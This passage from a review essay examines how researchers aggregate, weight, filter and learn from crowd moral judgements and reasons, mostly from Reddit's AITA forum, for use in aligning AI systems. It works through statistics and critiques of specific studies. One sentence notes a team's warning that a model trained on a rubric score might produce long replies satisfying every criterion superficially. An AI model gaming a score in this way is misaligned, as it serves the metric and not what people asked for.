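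*Morality in the mundane* examines which reasons commenters express, using 51,803 posts and about 3.7 million comments. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a comment blamed the poster and extracted the words that most influenced the prediction, with some preference for words from a dictionary of moral terms. They grouped these words by meaning into 86 clusters, such as "anger" and "law and order", and tested whether each cluster appeared more often for some posts than for others.

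The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by its odds in another. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In comments on posts about work, words for anger had an odds ratio of 2.01 for female authors compared with male ones. If such words appeared in 10 per cent of comments to men, they would appear in about 18 per cent of comments to women. Words judging appearance had a ratio of 1.79 in comments on posts about work and 2.1 on posts about safety. On posts about education, words about law and order had a ratio of 0.24, so commenters used them much more with men.

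The language also varied by topic. In the cluster for calm, violence and anger, comments on marriage included words such as "slapping" and "cheating on", while comments on education included "resentful" and "baffled". The study also inferred commenters' interests from the other forums they used. People who mostly posted in gaming or science forums were more likely to use words of obligation, such as "should" and "must", and those interested in art used more words of worry and concern.

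The differences suggest that the reasons people express depend partly on who is writing and who is being judged, but they are weaker evidence about how people reason. The extracted words are those that helped a model predict the verdict, and nobody checked them against human readings of the comments. The researchers trained the model on comments that scored above 100 and were written by people who had earned a badge, so it learned from reasons the crowd had rewarded. They then applied the resulting word list to all the comments.

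Men and women may also post about different events. If women more often describe colleagues who criticise their clothes, commenters will mention clothes without being biased against women. Explaining the effects of topic does not require bias either, since a comment about a slap has to mention the slap. To separate the effect of the author's gender from that of the story, researchers could show people posts that differ only in the author's gender and compare their verdicts and reasons.

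## Combining and learning from judgements by their reasons

A busy AITA thread contains hundreds of reasons of very uneven quality, but the forum's official verdict depends only on the most upvoted comment. Researchers have tried to make better use of the rest by weighting judgements according to the quality of their reasons, extracting the values people appeal to, deriving rules from what they write, or training models on the text. In each case a person or a model has to interpret the reasons, and often grade them, which brings in a moral standard the commenters may not share.

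### Weighting comments by how well they argue

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, treat each comment as a witness's testimony that deserves more weight if the commenter argues well. They started from a public archive of more than 30,000 AITA posts and selected 600 that had at least 50 comments and divided opinion sharply. To measure division, they calculated the entropy of the verdicts,

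H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of comments giving verdict i. They multiplied H by the share of comments that used NTA or YTA, and kept posts that scored above 0.9. If commenters use only those two codes, an even split scores 1 and a 70–30 split scores 0.88, which is too low. Dana's thread, with 25 comments against 15, would score 0.95, though it would need ten more comments to qualify.

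GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, then read every direct reply to each post and produced two sets of scores. The content scores are yes/no answers about whether the poster caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. The quality scores run from 1 to 5 and cover justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and freedom from bias. They determine two weights:

W_logic = (justification + deliberation) × non-bias

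W_ethic = (ethical principle + fairness) × non-bias

The first weight applies to a comment's answers about harm and intent, which the team treats as matters of fact. The second applies to its answers about empathy and apology, which the team treats as matters of character. For example, the model might give the earlier comment that blamed Dana for breaking her promise at short notice 4 for justification, 2 for deliberation, 3 for ethical principle, 2 for fairness and 3 for non-bias. The comment's answers about harm and intent would then have a weight of 18, and those about empathy and apology a weight of 15.

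Weights range from 2 to 50, so one comment can count 25 times as much as another. Under the paper's formula, the lowest non-bias score gives a comment a fifth of the weight that the highest score would, although according to the paper's description it halves the weight.

The next step uses Z3, a Microsoft program that looks for answers satisfying a set of logical constraints. Each comment contributes four "soft" constraints, such as "there was harm", which the program may break at a cost equal to the comment's weight. Z3 finds the four answers with the lowest total cost, and a fixed table turns them into a verdict:

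| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | NTA |
| Yes | Yes | Either | YTA |
| Yes | No | Yes | NAH |
| Yes | No | No | ESH |

The solver only takes a weighted majority vote on each of the four questions, which is less than this description suggests and could be done without a solver. Each constraint concerns a single question and, according to the appendix, the team added no hard constraints, so nothing links one answer to another. The total penalty is therefore the sum of four separate penalties, and Z3 can minimise each one independently. On harm, the penalty for answering "yes" is the combined weight of the comments that deny harm, and the penalty for "no" is the combined weight of those that affirm it. Z3 picks the answer with the smaller penalty. Munir and colleagues describe the outcome as logically coherent, but because the answers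 weren't linked, there were no contradictions for the solver to resolve.

The paper illustrates the method with one expert comment of weight 50 that disagrees with ten "trolls" of weight 5 each, and says the solver will side with the expert. But the trolls' weights also total 50, so this is a tie, and an eleventh troll would outvote the expert. Weighting makes it harder for trolls to win by numbers but does not prevent it.

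The method also ignores each commenter's verdict and uses only the four content answers. The model has to answer yes or no to all four. If a comment doesn't mention an apology and the model records "no", the method counts the comment at full weight as testimony that the poster never apologised.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting on each question separately can produce a verdict that most of the judges reject. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla comment on a post and their comments have equal weight:

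| | Harm? | Intent? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | YTA |
| Ben | Yes | No | NAH or ESH |
| Carla | No | Yes | NTA |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | YTA |

Two of the three say there was harm and two say there was intent, so the poster is guilty under the rule. But only Anna thinks the poster is guilty. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma.

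With a third question, the method can even return a verdict that nobody holds. In this example, all three judges agree that the poster did not apologise:

| | Harm? | Intent? | Empathy? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No | ESH |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | YTA |
| Carla | No | No | Yes | NTA |
| Majority on each question | Yes | No | Yes | NAH |

Voting by question can still be reasonable. It produces a verdict with a justification in which a majority supports every step, which a court that has to publish its reasons may want. It also makes good use of the judges' knowledge if they are reliable about each fact. Counting their verdicts would respect their overall opinions, but it might leave the group without a justification that most of them accept.

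But in everyday morality, people also disagree about which verdict the facts justify. Carla may think that trying to hurt someone deserves a YTA even if the attempt fails, but the table would still assign her NTA. Researchers could check how often this happens by applying the table to each comment separately and comparing the result with the code the commenter used. If the two often differ, the table is replacing the commenters' moral views with those of its designers.

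### Why so many verdicts changed

The method changed 372 of the 600 verdicts (62 per cent), most often from NTA to YTA. The paper's "majority label" is the code in the highest-scoring comment, following Reddit's rule. The threads were chosen because opinion was closely divided, so that code may well differ from the one most commenters used. Any method that counted all the comments might therefore have made some of the same changes, and an unweighted count would show how many.

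Munir and colleagues see the shift towards blame as a gain in accountability. They suggest that careful commenters notice what posters leave out, and that upvotes tend to reinforce whichever opinion became popular first. In one post whose verdict changed from NTA to YTA, the poster had called someone a creep and slammed a door. Many commenters excused this because the poster's sister had been intrusive, but several who argued their case better pointed out that the person called a creep was autistic.

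That explanation is plausible, but the table may also account for much of the shift. It treats all intentional harm as wrong and doesn't separately consider provocation, consent, past behaviour or proportionality. The paper concedes that its four questions are too few. It also says that "harm" in the table means unjustified harm, which would allow for some excuses. But GPT-5.1 must then work out from each comment whether the harm was unjustified, which is most of the moral question.

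The team carried out two human evaluations. In the first, reviewers checked the model's scores and explanations for 400 comments and accepted 81 per cent of them. The most common faults were insufficient justification (10 per cent) and attributing something to the wrong person (7 per cent). In the second, three reviewers divided 50 high-conflict posts among themselves, and the solver's verdicts agreed with theirs on 43 (86 per cent). With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 74 to 93 per cent. Only one person reviewed each post, so we can't tell how often the reviewers would have agreed with one another.

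The reviewers knew neither Reddit's verdict nor the solver's answers to the four questions. The paper does not say whether they gave their own verdicts or were shown the solver's verdict and asked whether it was right. The second would be an easier test for the solver to pass. If they gave their own verdicts, and the solver had changed the verdict on 62 per cent of these posts too, they could have agreed with Reddit on at most 26 of the 50. That would be good evidence for the method, but the paper does not report how often the reviewers agreed with Reddit.

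The quality scores have some basis in moral philosophy. Rawls also wanted judges to deliberate, consider both sides and allow for their own biases, so giving such judges more weight is a fair attempt to apply his idea. But he wanted considered judgements to be intuitive, whereas W_ethic is higher for commenters who ground their verdicts in ethical principles. The scores also describe a piece of writing, which may be a poor guide to its author.

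A language model may give comments higher scores just because they are fluent. "She promised" could be a decisive reason, but it would probably score poorly for justification and deliberation because it is short. The first human evaluation doesn't rule out this bias, since reviewers may also be impressed by good prose. A direct test would be to write the same reason in plain and polished versions and compare their weights.

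### Extracting values from reasons

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording which values people appeal to without grading how well they argue. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. For their Moral Dilemma Dataset, they collected 22,451 AITA posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies, then kept the comments that used NTA or YTA.

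Language models train on Reddit and might have memorised a thread, so the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each story in neutral terms. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling came from AITA, and discarded it if the model ever answered yes. Only 7.2 per cent of the posts remained. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma, each with a verdict and a written reason. Commenters judged the original posts while models judged the retellings, so lost details might explain some of the differences between their judgements.

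Machidon and colleagues gave their annotators a fixed list of principles, whereas Russo and colleagues built their list from what people and models wrote. An existing classifier found 3,783 different value expressions in the reasons, some as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software grouped them by meaning into 73 clusters, GPT-4o-mini named the clusters, and five people corrected and merged them into 60 values. Before this editing, the clusters overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. The boundary between values such as "care" and "compassion" is therefore partly the editors' choice.

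The team asked ten language models, all since superseded, to judge the same dilemmas repeatedly. They measured the gap between the share of people who judged the conduct acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. If 60 per cent of commenters judged Dana's conduct acceptable and a model did so 85 per cent of the time, the gap would be 25 percentage points. A panel that combined several models did best, with an average gap of 22 points. When people were almost evenly split, the panel's gap rose to about 30 points, and even the best single models often gave one answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

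The models also mentioned a narrower range of values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

To widen the range, Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, such as family, they estimate how often commenters invoke each of the 60 values, using the frequencies across the whole dataset as a starting point. They then draw a random profile for every human judgement of a dilemma. Each profile contains a few values with weights that add up to 1, and the model has to use them to reach its verdict. One profile for Dana's case might be responsibility 0.5, care 0.3 and honesty 0.2, while the next might put most weight on freedom.

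This reduced the average gap from 22 to 8 points, and from 31 to 5 where people disagreed most. The ten most common values' share of the models' mentions fell to 51.3 per cent. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the main kinds of moral concern, brought no improvement, so the finer detail seems to matter.

The profiles came from the same reasons that accompanied the test judgements. They describe whole topics and contain no verdicts, so the models could not copy answers from them, but a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing. The large gain on divisive cases might simply reflect more varied answers, because anything that makes a model vary its answers will bring it closer to people who are split almost evenly. The failure of the six-category profiles counts against this explanation, but drawing values at random from the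 list of 60 would be a better control.

A list of values also leaves out most of the argument. One commenter might blame Dana for showing her sister too little respect, while another clears her because her sister has never respected her time. Both would count as mentions of respect. Nobody grades these reasons, but counting them still favours common ones. If commenters often appeal to a value that deserves little weight, the profiles will give it too much.

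### From reasons to rules

Rules can retain more of a reason's content because they state what the reason requires in a given situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes moral graph elicitation as a way to obtain such guidance. A chatbot interviews people about how a model should respond to a particular request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do.

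The chatbot interviewer asks what people pay attention to when they make choices of this kind and sets aside criteria that are merely practical. For someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, whether the place is open is a practical matter, but whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects something the person cares about. The chatbot writes the remaining criteria on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. For the abortion request, the criteria included whether the model could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to and whether it could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

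Participants then say which of two cards is wiser in the given context. In the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if, having learned to choose by A, they would no longer need B. A might make clear what was important about B, or balance B against other concerns. Each answer adds a link from one card to a wiser one, and the links form the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to voting or averaging because people learn, and they argue that an average would miss the wisest values.

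They tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although no one had designated these people as experts.

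The process resembles reflective equilibrium more than an AITA thread does, since people examine what they care about and compare it with alternatives. Their approval is evidence that the process seemed fair, but only weak evidence that the top values are wise. Each link in the graph is also a choice between two options, so it has some of the same problems as preference labels. For example, a participant may choose a card because it is better written. Having a chatbot write the cards probably reduces the advantage of eloquent participants, but it also replaces everyone's wording with the chatbot's.

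The interview also restricts what people can contribute. If someone says "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot treats this as an ideological slogan and asks about meaningful choices the person has made. The resulting card may be easier for opponents to sympathise with, but it contains only what the person pays attention to when choosing. It leaves out their claim about right and wrong, which they may have thought about carefully. The designers' definition of a value therefore excludes a moral reason before any participant can assess it.

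OpenAI used people's reasons to revise its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their rankings. A separate model ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

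The company tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model examined the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether people's explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But as the number of participants grows, a researcher cannot read every response.

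The automated version is partly circular, because the same ranking model identifies the problem and tests the solution. The results depend on how that model interprets the Spec, which its earlier training on human preferences may have influenced. The test also uses only rankings, so a rule could pass even if it had nothing to do with people's reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Participants also judged each reply in isolation, without considering wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation. The company weighed such effects internally and adopted only some of the proposals.

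A later project used the same study to score replies directly. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated six ready-made criteria for each request, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Each criterion that a reply meets contributes

mean rating × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of people who rated it, and the total is then divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root limits the influence of numbers. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it contributes 12. Participants could not see one another's additions, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. If that person gives it 10, it contributes 10, almost as much as the criterion that 16 people supported.

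Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on newly written replies to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, whether or not they had taken part in the original study. The scores ordered about three quarters of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking. A shortened version with at most four compatible criteria per request did equally well. The criteria therefore contain information about what people prefer, but they predict any one person's choices only modestly.

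A developer can inspect and dispute these criteria, which is an advantage over a single reward number. If a criterion seems mistaken, the developer can remove it and see whether the ranking changes. But some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. Models helped decide which criteria were unclear or redundant, and the shortened set tends to favour the dominant views in the sample. The team also warns that a model trained to maximise the score might produce long replies that satisfy every item superficially, even if nobody had asked for length.

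### Training on the text of reasons

The most direct way to use reasons is to train a model on them. Standard reward models learn from preference labels, which identify the preferred response but not the evidence for it, as *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out. Newer "generative" reward models write out a reason before giving a verdict, so developers can reward them for the reason as well as the verdict.

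*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) provides a controlled comparison. Its research team trained two versions of the same model to judge answers. The training was identical except for the reward. One version earned a reward only for choosing the correct answer, while the other's reward was

R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome,

where a second language model graded the rationale. Because the two parts are multiplied, a wrong verdict with a reward of zero earns nothing, however good the reasoning, and a correct verdict earns little if its reasons are poor. The version trained on reasons did better overall, with an especially large advantage in judging computer code.

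This is encouraging, but the benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, logic and code, where one can often check whether a reasoning step is correct. Whoever grades the reasons in a moral dispute first has to decide what makes a moral reason good. If a language model grades them, the trained model may learn the grader's moral outlook and any bias it has toward fluent prose.

Many projects also lack human reasons to train on. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a model on about 40,500 examples that include reasons, then uses it to write reasons for a million existing labels. These reasons are rationalisations, because the model is given the verdict and has to support it. Two groups can give identical labels for different reasons, as in the earlier example of the broken promise, and a model that sees only the labels cannot tell the groups apart. The generated reasons might help another model learn to reason,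 but they cannot show why people judged as they did.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a method that asks people to compare two stretches of a simulated agent's behaviour and choose one or mark them as equal. They can also give several justifications related to safety. However, the method deals with safe behaviour, which is narrower than morality.

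The Moral Integrity Corpus comes closer to moral judgement. Adams and colleagues had language models score replies for values such as care and fairness, then chose the reply whose scores best matched a target. In some tests they included five similar examples in the prompt, with crowd workers' rules of thumb as the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 55.1 per cent with one model and from 55.8 to 56.2 with another. These gains are small, and the reasons may not have caused them, because the examples also supplied scores. A second dataset had no human reasons, so the team used reasons written by a model, and accuracy rose by 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points.

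These experiments test whether models can predict preferences, match annotations or solve problems with known answers, and none uses considered moral judgement as its target. A suitable experiment would train copies of one model on the same verdicts, either alone or with the commenters' reasons, and test them on verdicts that people reached after hearing both sides and deliberating. Another copy should train on the same reasons attached to the wrong cases. If it did as well as the copy with the correct reasons, any improvement over verdicts alone would have come from the extra text.

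### Eliciting verdicts without human labels

Developers may not need to collect public judgements if models have already learned enough about morality from their general training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this with Internal Coherence Maximization. The method starts with a few random labels on a set of moral statements, then keeps adding and changing labels to raise an overall score. The score rises when the model can predict each label from the others, and falls when labels contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B and also B above A. Developers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

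The team used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample of 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the labels from every model matched the human labels at least 81 per cent of the time. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels. On the ETHICS dataset, the smallest model's accuracy on everyday morality rose from 67 to 96 per cent. Utilitarian comparisons were harder, and another small model improved only from 52 to 60 per cent.

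The method also reduced social bias, which the team measured with questions about human rights adapted from those Jiang and colleagues had put to Delphi. The models' error rate averaged 12.0 per cent before further training, 9.9 per cent in their chatbot versions and 4.1 per cent with the new method. Delphi, which had learned from human labels, denied rights in 1.3 per cent of cases, though the models and procedures differ too much for a strict comparison.

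These results make it harder to justify collecting more verdicts without reasons on short, uncontroversial cases, but they don't show that models can do without human judgement. Alizadeh and colleagues still used human labels to decide which answers were correct, and the models had been trained on vast amounts of human writing, which may have included some of the test items because both datasets had been public for years.

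Coherence is also a weak standard when nothing outside the model can correct its labels. Brandt complained that fitting moral convictions together might only reshuffle people's prejudices, and a widespread prejudice would be easy for a model to predict from its other labels. The method produces verdicts without reasons, so a critic has no argument to examine. Because it looks for a single consistent set of labels, it is least suited to divisive cases like Dana's, where either label leaves out one side.

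## Filtering out defective judgements

Some public judgements are not worth including, however a developer combines them. A commenter may have skimmed the post, typed the wrong code or pasted in a chatbot's reply. Researchers filter out such records, and their choice of filter affects which moral views remain in the corpus.

### Defects and disagreements

A judgement is defective if something went wrong in how the judge reached it. In public data, the cause is usually one of these:

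- **Ignorance.** A commenter clears Dana because he missed the line about her sister losing the money for her trip.
- **Confusion.** A commenter means to blame the sister but writes YTA, forgetting that the code refers to the poster.
- **Partiality.** A friend of Dana's recognises the story and defends her.
- **Insincerity.** Someone posts an outrageous verdict as a joke.
- **No human author.** Someone asks a chatbot for a verdict and posts it unread.

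In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) give a similar list of errors and explain why it is fair to call them errors. People who disagree about morality still accuse one another of being misinformed, confused or biased. They accept that these are faults, even if they overlook them in themselves, so a researcher who removes judgements with these faults is applying a standard that people already hold.

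A judgement can seem wrong without being defective. Someone might read Dana's post twice, have no stake in it, and conclude that favours between adult sisters never create obligations. Most people would think this is wrong, but there may be no fault in how the commenter reached it. A filter should therefore test how a judgement was made, not its content. Otherwise the researcher will select public views that suit their own, and the corpus can no longer serve as a check on the researcher's views.

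Researchers usually have only the text of a comment, so they have to infer from it how the commenter judged. A rough test of a filter is to take a comment it removes and imagine it with the opposite verdict and an equally good reason. If the filter would keep the second version, it is probably removing comments for their moral view rather than for a defect in the judgement.

Sincere bigotry is a hard case. Suppose a commenter reads the post carefully and writes that Dana owed her sister nothing, because the sister had married a man of another race. If this judgement rests on false beliefs about that race, the commenter is ignorant. If the commenter agrees, when asked, that race should not affect whether people keep promises, they are partial by their own standard. But some people would say on reflection that race should count. Their judgement is abhorrent, but it isn't defective in the sense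 used here.

A developer can still refuse to train an assistant on the comment, and probably should. That is a moral decision about what the assistant ought to learn, and the developer should record it as one. A test set meant to describe public opinion should keep the comment, because deleting it would make prejudice look rarer than it is.

Anger is less clearly a defect, because it counts as one only if it made the commenter overlook or misweigh something, and readers can seldom tell that from the text. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count intense anger, disgust and fear as sources of error because these emotions can make people focus on a few facts, or on irrelevant ones. But a commenter who is furious about the sister's lost money may have understood the case better than a calm one.

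### What common filters remove

The simplest filter is a minimum length. *Morality in the mundane* required at least fifteen characters of reasoning. This would exclude bare verdicts, which nobody can check even if they are sound, but also short reasons such as "She promised", which has twelve characters.

Other filters remove whole cases. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* kept only the 7,500 posts with at least 50 comments, so that its labels would reflect robust discussion. More comments give a better estimate of what the forum's users think, but they are no evidence that any of the comments was careful. The threshold also favours disputes that people enjoy arguing about. The median anecdote in Scruples has eight verdicts, so a threshold of 50 would probably remove most of that corpus.

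The same study dropped comments with the code INFO, as many do. This is convenient because INFO isn't a verdict, but it discards evidence that the post leaves out something commenters need to know. In a thread with many INFO comments, the other commenters were probably judging in ignorance. Researchers could count the INFO comments before deleting them and use the count to filter out such judgements.

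Vote filters rely on readers to identify good judgements. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2025) added up the scores of the comments on each side, took the side with the larger total as the community's verdict, and discarded posts where the total was below 10. This method uses more of the thread than Reddit's own rule. If one comment clearing Dana scores 200 and five blaming her score 50 each, Reddit's flair would clear her but the totals would blame her by 250 to 200. But a score still measures only readers' approval, whatever their reasons for it.

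Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" for the third option. These catch people who click without reading, and they satisfy the rule about testing how a judgement was made, since the correct answer has nothing to do with morality. They are much less useful against language models, which can answer typical checks, arguably better than people can, according to work reviewed in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026).

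Toxicity filters use a classifier to find insults, threats and similar language. Developers have good reasons to keep abuse out of a chatbot's training data, but rudeness is poor evidence of a defective judgement, especially on a forum whose official verdict is an insult. Such a filter might delete "You're an asshole, she was counting on you" and keep the racist comment about the sister's marriage if it is politely worded.

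### How removing split votes makes morality look settled

Many datasets also drop examples on which people disagree. For *JETHICS*, crowd workers in Japan wrote and labelled examples, and three or four other workers checked whether each label was appropriate. The majority decided the final label, and the team excluded examples on which the checkers split.

Such exclusions hide disagreement in two ways. Suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 settled cases, on which 95 per cent of the public would give the same verdict, and 1,000 contested cases, on which 60 per cent would. Three randomly chosen people judge each case, and the researchers keep it only if all three agree. The chance of that is

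p³ + (1 − p)³,

where p is the share of the public on the larger side. It comes to about 86 per cent for a settled case and 28 per cent for a contested one. Around 857 settled and 280 contested cases survive, so the contested share falls from a half to a quarter. The 280 survivors then look unanimous, although 40 per cent of the public would disagree with the majority on each. In about 23 per cent of them, all three judges happened to come from the smaller side, so the label is the minority view.

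The effect is weaker if "split" means only a tie. Three checkers answering yes or no cannot tie, and four would tie on 35 per cent of the contested cases. *JETHICS* describes the excluded examples both as split and as showing significant disagreement, so the exact rule is uncertain.

Agreement among the checkers varied greatly between the dataset's categories. The paper measures it with kappa, which corrects for chance:

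κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for whether a role carries a certain duty, but only 0.18 for which of two situations involves greater well-being. If chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.18 means that checkers agreed 59 per cent of the time. But if they approved 90 per cent of labels, chance agreement would be 82 per cent and the same kappa would mean 85 per cent agreement. The score therefore cannot show by itself how contested these examples were.

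The paper attributes the low score to the highly subjective nature of well-being, and says that the dataset's quality is not compromised because the team removed examples with significant disagreement. If that explanation is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because removing the disputed examples makes the labels more consistent but also removes the evidence that people differ about well-being. GPT-4o later matched 93 per cent of a sample of these labels, which shows that it can predict the labels left after filtering but is much weaker evidence of how it handles questions that divide people.

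There can be good reasons to set split cases aside. Rawls would not have counted them as considered judgements, and a vote may split because the example is badly written and two checkers imagine different situations. Stated reasons help to distinguish a badly written example from a moral disagreement. If those who blame Dana think her sister had no alternative and those who clear her think a neighbour was available, the description needs rewriting. If both groups accept the same facts but disagree about what a promise requires, the split is a finding about morality, and the corpus should keep it along with the number of people on each side.

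### Leniency towards people like oneself

Partiality is harder to filter out, because a single comment rarely reveals it. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) of the University of Maryland looked for it across many comments. They identified AITA users who had given their own age and gender in a post, then collected those users' verdicts on other people. They kept users only if a text-matching rule and a language model extracted the same details, to avoid mistakes such as reading "I'm 24" as a 24-year-old man. This left 126,716 comments on 36,163 posts from 2018 to 2022.

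They then modelled the probability π that a commenter would clear the poster:

ln(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂A + other terms.

G is 1 if the commenter and poster share a gender and 0 otherwise. A measures how close they are in age. It is 0 when they are the same age and falls by 1 each time the ratio of their ages grows by a factor of 1.5, so it is −1 when a 20-year-old judges a 30-year-old. The other terms control for the gender and age of each person, the post's topic, length and score, and the habits of individual commenters.

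A commenter was 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of the same gender, and 1.0 point more likely for each step closer in age. These effects are small, given that about 70 per cent of all verdicts cleared the poster. The gender effect was 5.4 points when the poster and their opponent were of different genders, and indistinguishable from zero when they were of the same gender. The age effect was weaker among older commenters.

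A small effect can still matter when one group writes most of the comments. Women wrote 81 per cent of the comments in this sample, so 82 per cent of the comments to female posters came from women, but only 20 per cent of those to male posters came from men. With a same-gender bonus of 3.2 points, that difference alone would give female posters an advantage of about two points, even if men and women were equally partial to their own gender.

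The result may partly or wholly reflect differences in knowledge rather than partiality. Rawls wanted judges to have sympathetic knowledge of the interests in a case, and a woman may understand better than a man what a female poster was facing. That would also explain why the effect appeared only in disputes between men and women, where such knowledge matters most, but partiality would produce the same pattern. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by giving every judge a fuller account of both parties' experience. If missing knowledge is the cause, the gap should shrink.

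An earlier study, *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), reported a larger difference between judgements of men and women. It trained a classifier on AITA comments and applied it to the top comments on two relationship forums. The classifier labelled 33 per cent of judgements of men as negative on one forum and 35 per cent on the other, compared with 27 per cent of judgements of women on both. But men and women may post about different things, and the comparison did not allow for this.

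Betti and colleagues tried to do so by pairing AITA stories from 2014 to 2020 that were alike except for the poster's gender. They trained a model to predict the poster's gender from the story, randomly swapping words such as "wife" and "husband" so that it could not rely on them. They then matched posts that had similar predictions and meanings, the same topic, and posters no more than five years apart in age. Overall, they found no direct effect of gender on the verdict, but men received more negative judgements in stories about friendship and relationships. The 2021 finding may therefore have been partly right about the forums it covered.

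The matched comparison assumed that the judges of every story are a random sample of the same population, and Hou and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. The two results are still compatible, because Betti and colleagues compared community verdicts, and a shift from 70 to 72 per cent in individual verdicts would hardly ever change the community verdict.

No filter can remove this kind of bias. If sharing a gender changes about three verdicts in a hundred, nobody can tell which three, and deleting every same-gender comment would discard 61 per cent of the sample. A model trained on the verdicts could still learn the bias. In a university news article by Herd (2026), Daumé warns that AI systems might favour people in the same way, probably to a greater degree.

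### Verdicts that no person reached

Machine-written comments are the clearest candidates for removal, since there may be no human judgement behind them, but it is hard to say how common they are. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) applied Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, to comments from 2022 to 2024 on 51 Reddit forums, including r/AITAH, which resembles AITA. It counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 0.99. On this measure, machine text was marginal overall but accounted for up to 9 per cent of comments in some forums in some months.

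Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled the estimate. The estimate also covers only the 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments that had at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because detectors do badly on short texts. AITA comments average 57 words, so most of them would be too short to examine.

Some of the detections look doubtful too. The highest peak was in r/teenagers, where the detector had flagged text as machine-written even before ChatGPT's release. That early text lacked punctuation and was repetitive. La Cava and colleagues attribute it to older text generators, but it could also be careless writing or spam posted by teenagers.

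*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) later used the same detector and found that GPT-4o was the only language model whose comments the detector could reliably identify. In a sample of 223,775 comments, machine-written comments fell by 5.7 per cent in information-seeking forums relative to other forums. This is evidence against a surge specific to those forums, but it doesn't give the overall share of machine-written comments, and the proportion of recent AITA verdicts written by machines remains unknown.

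Paid surveys may be worse affected. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy with 250 Americans recruited from two crowdsourcing platforms. They judged that under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80 per cent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These are estimates based on signs such as pasted text, because the researchers could not be certain who had used one. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the choice of platform matters more than most later filtering. Moral corpora collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, are less likely to contain answers written by language models.

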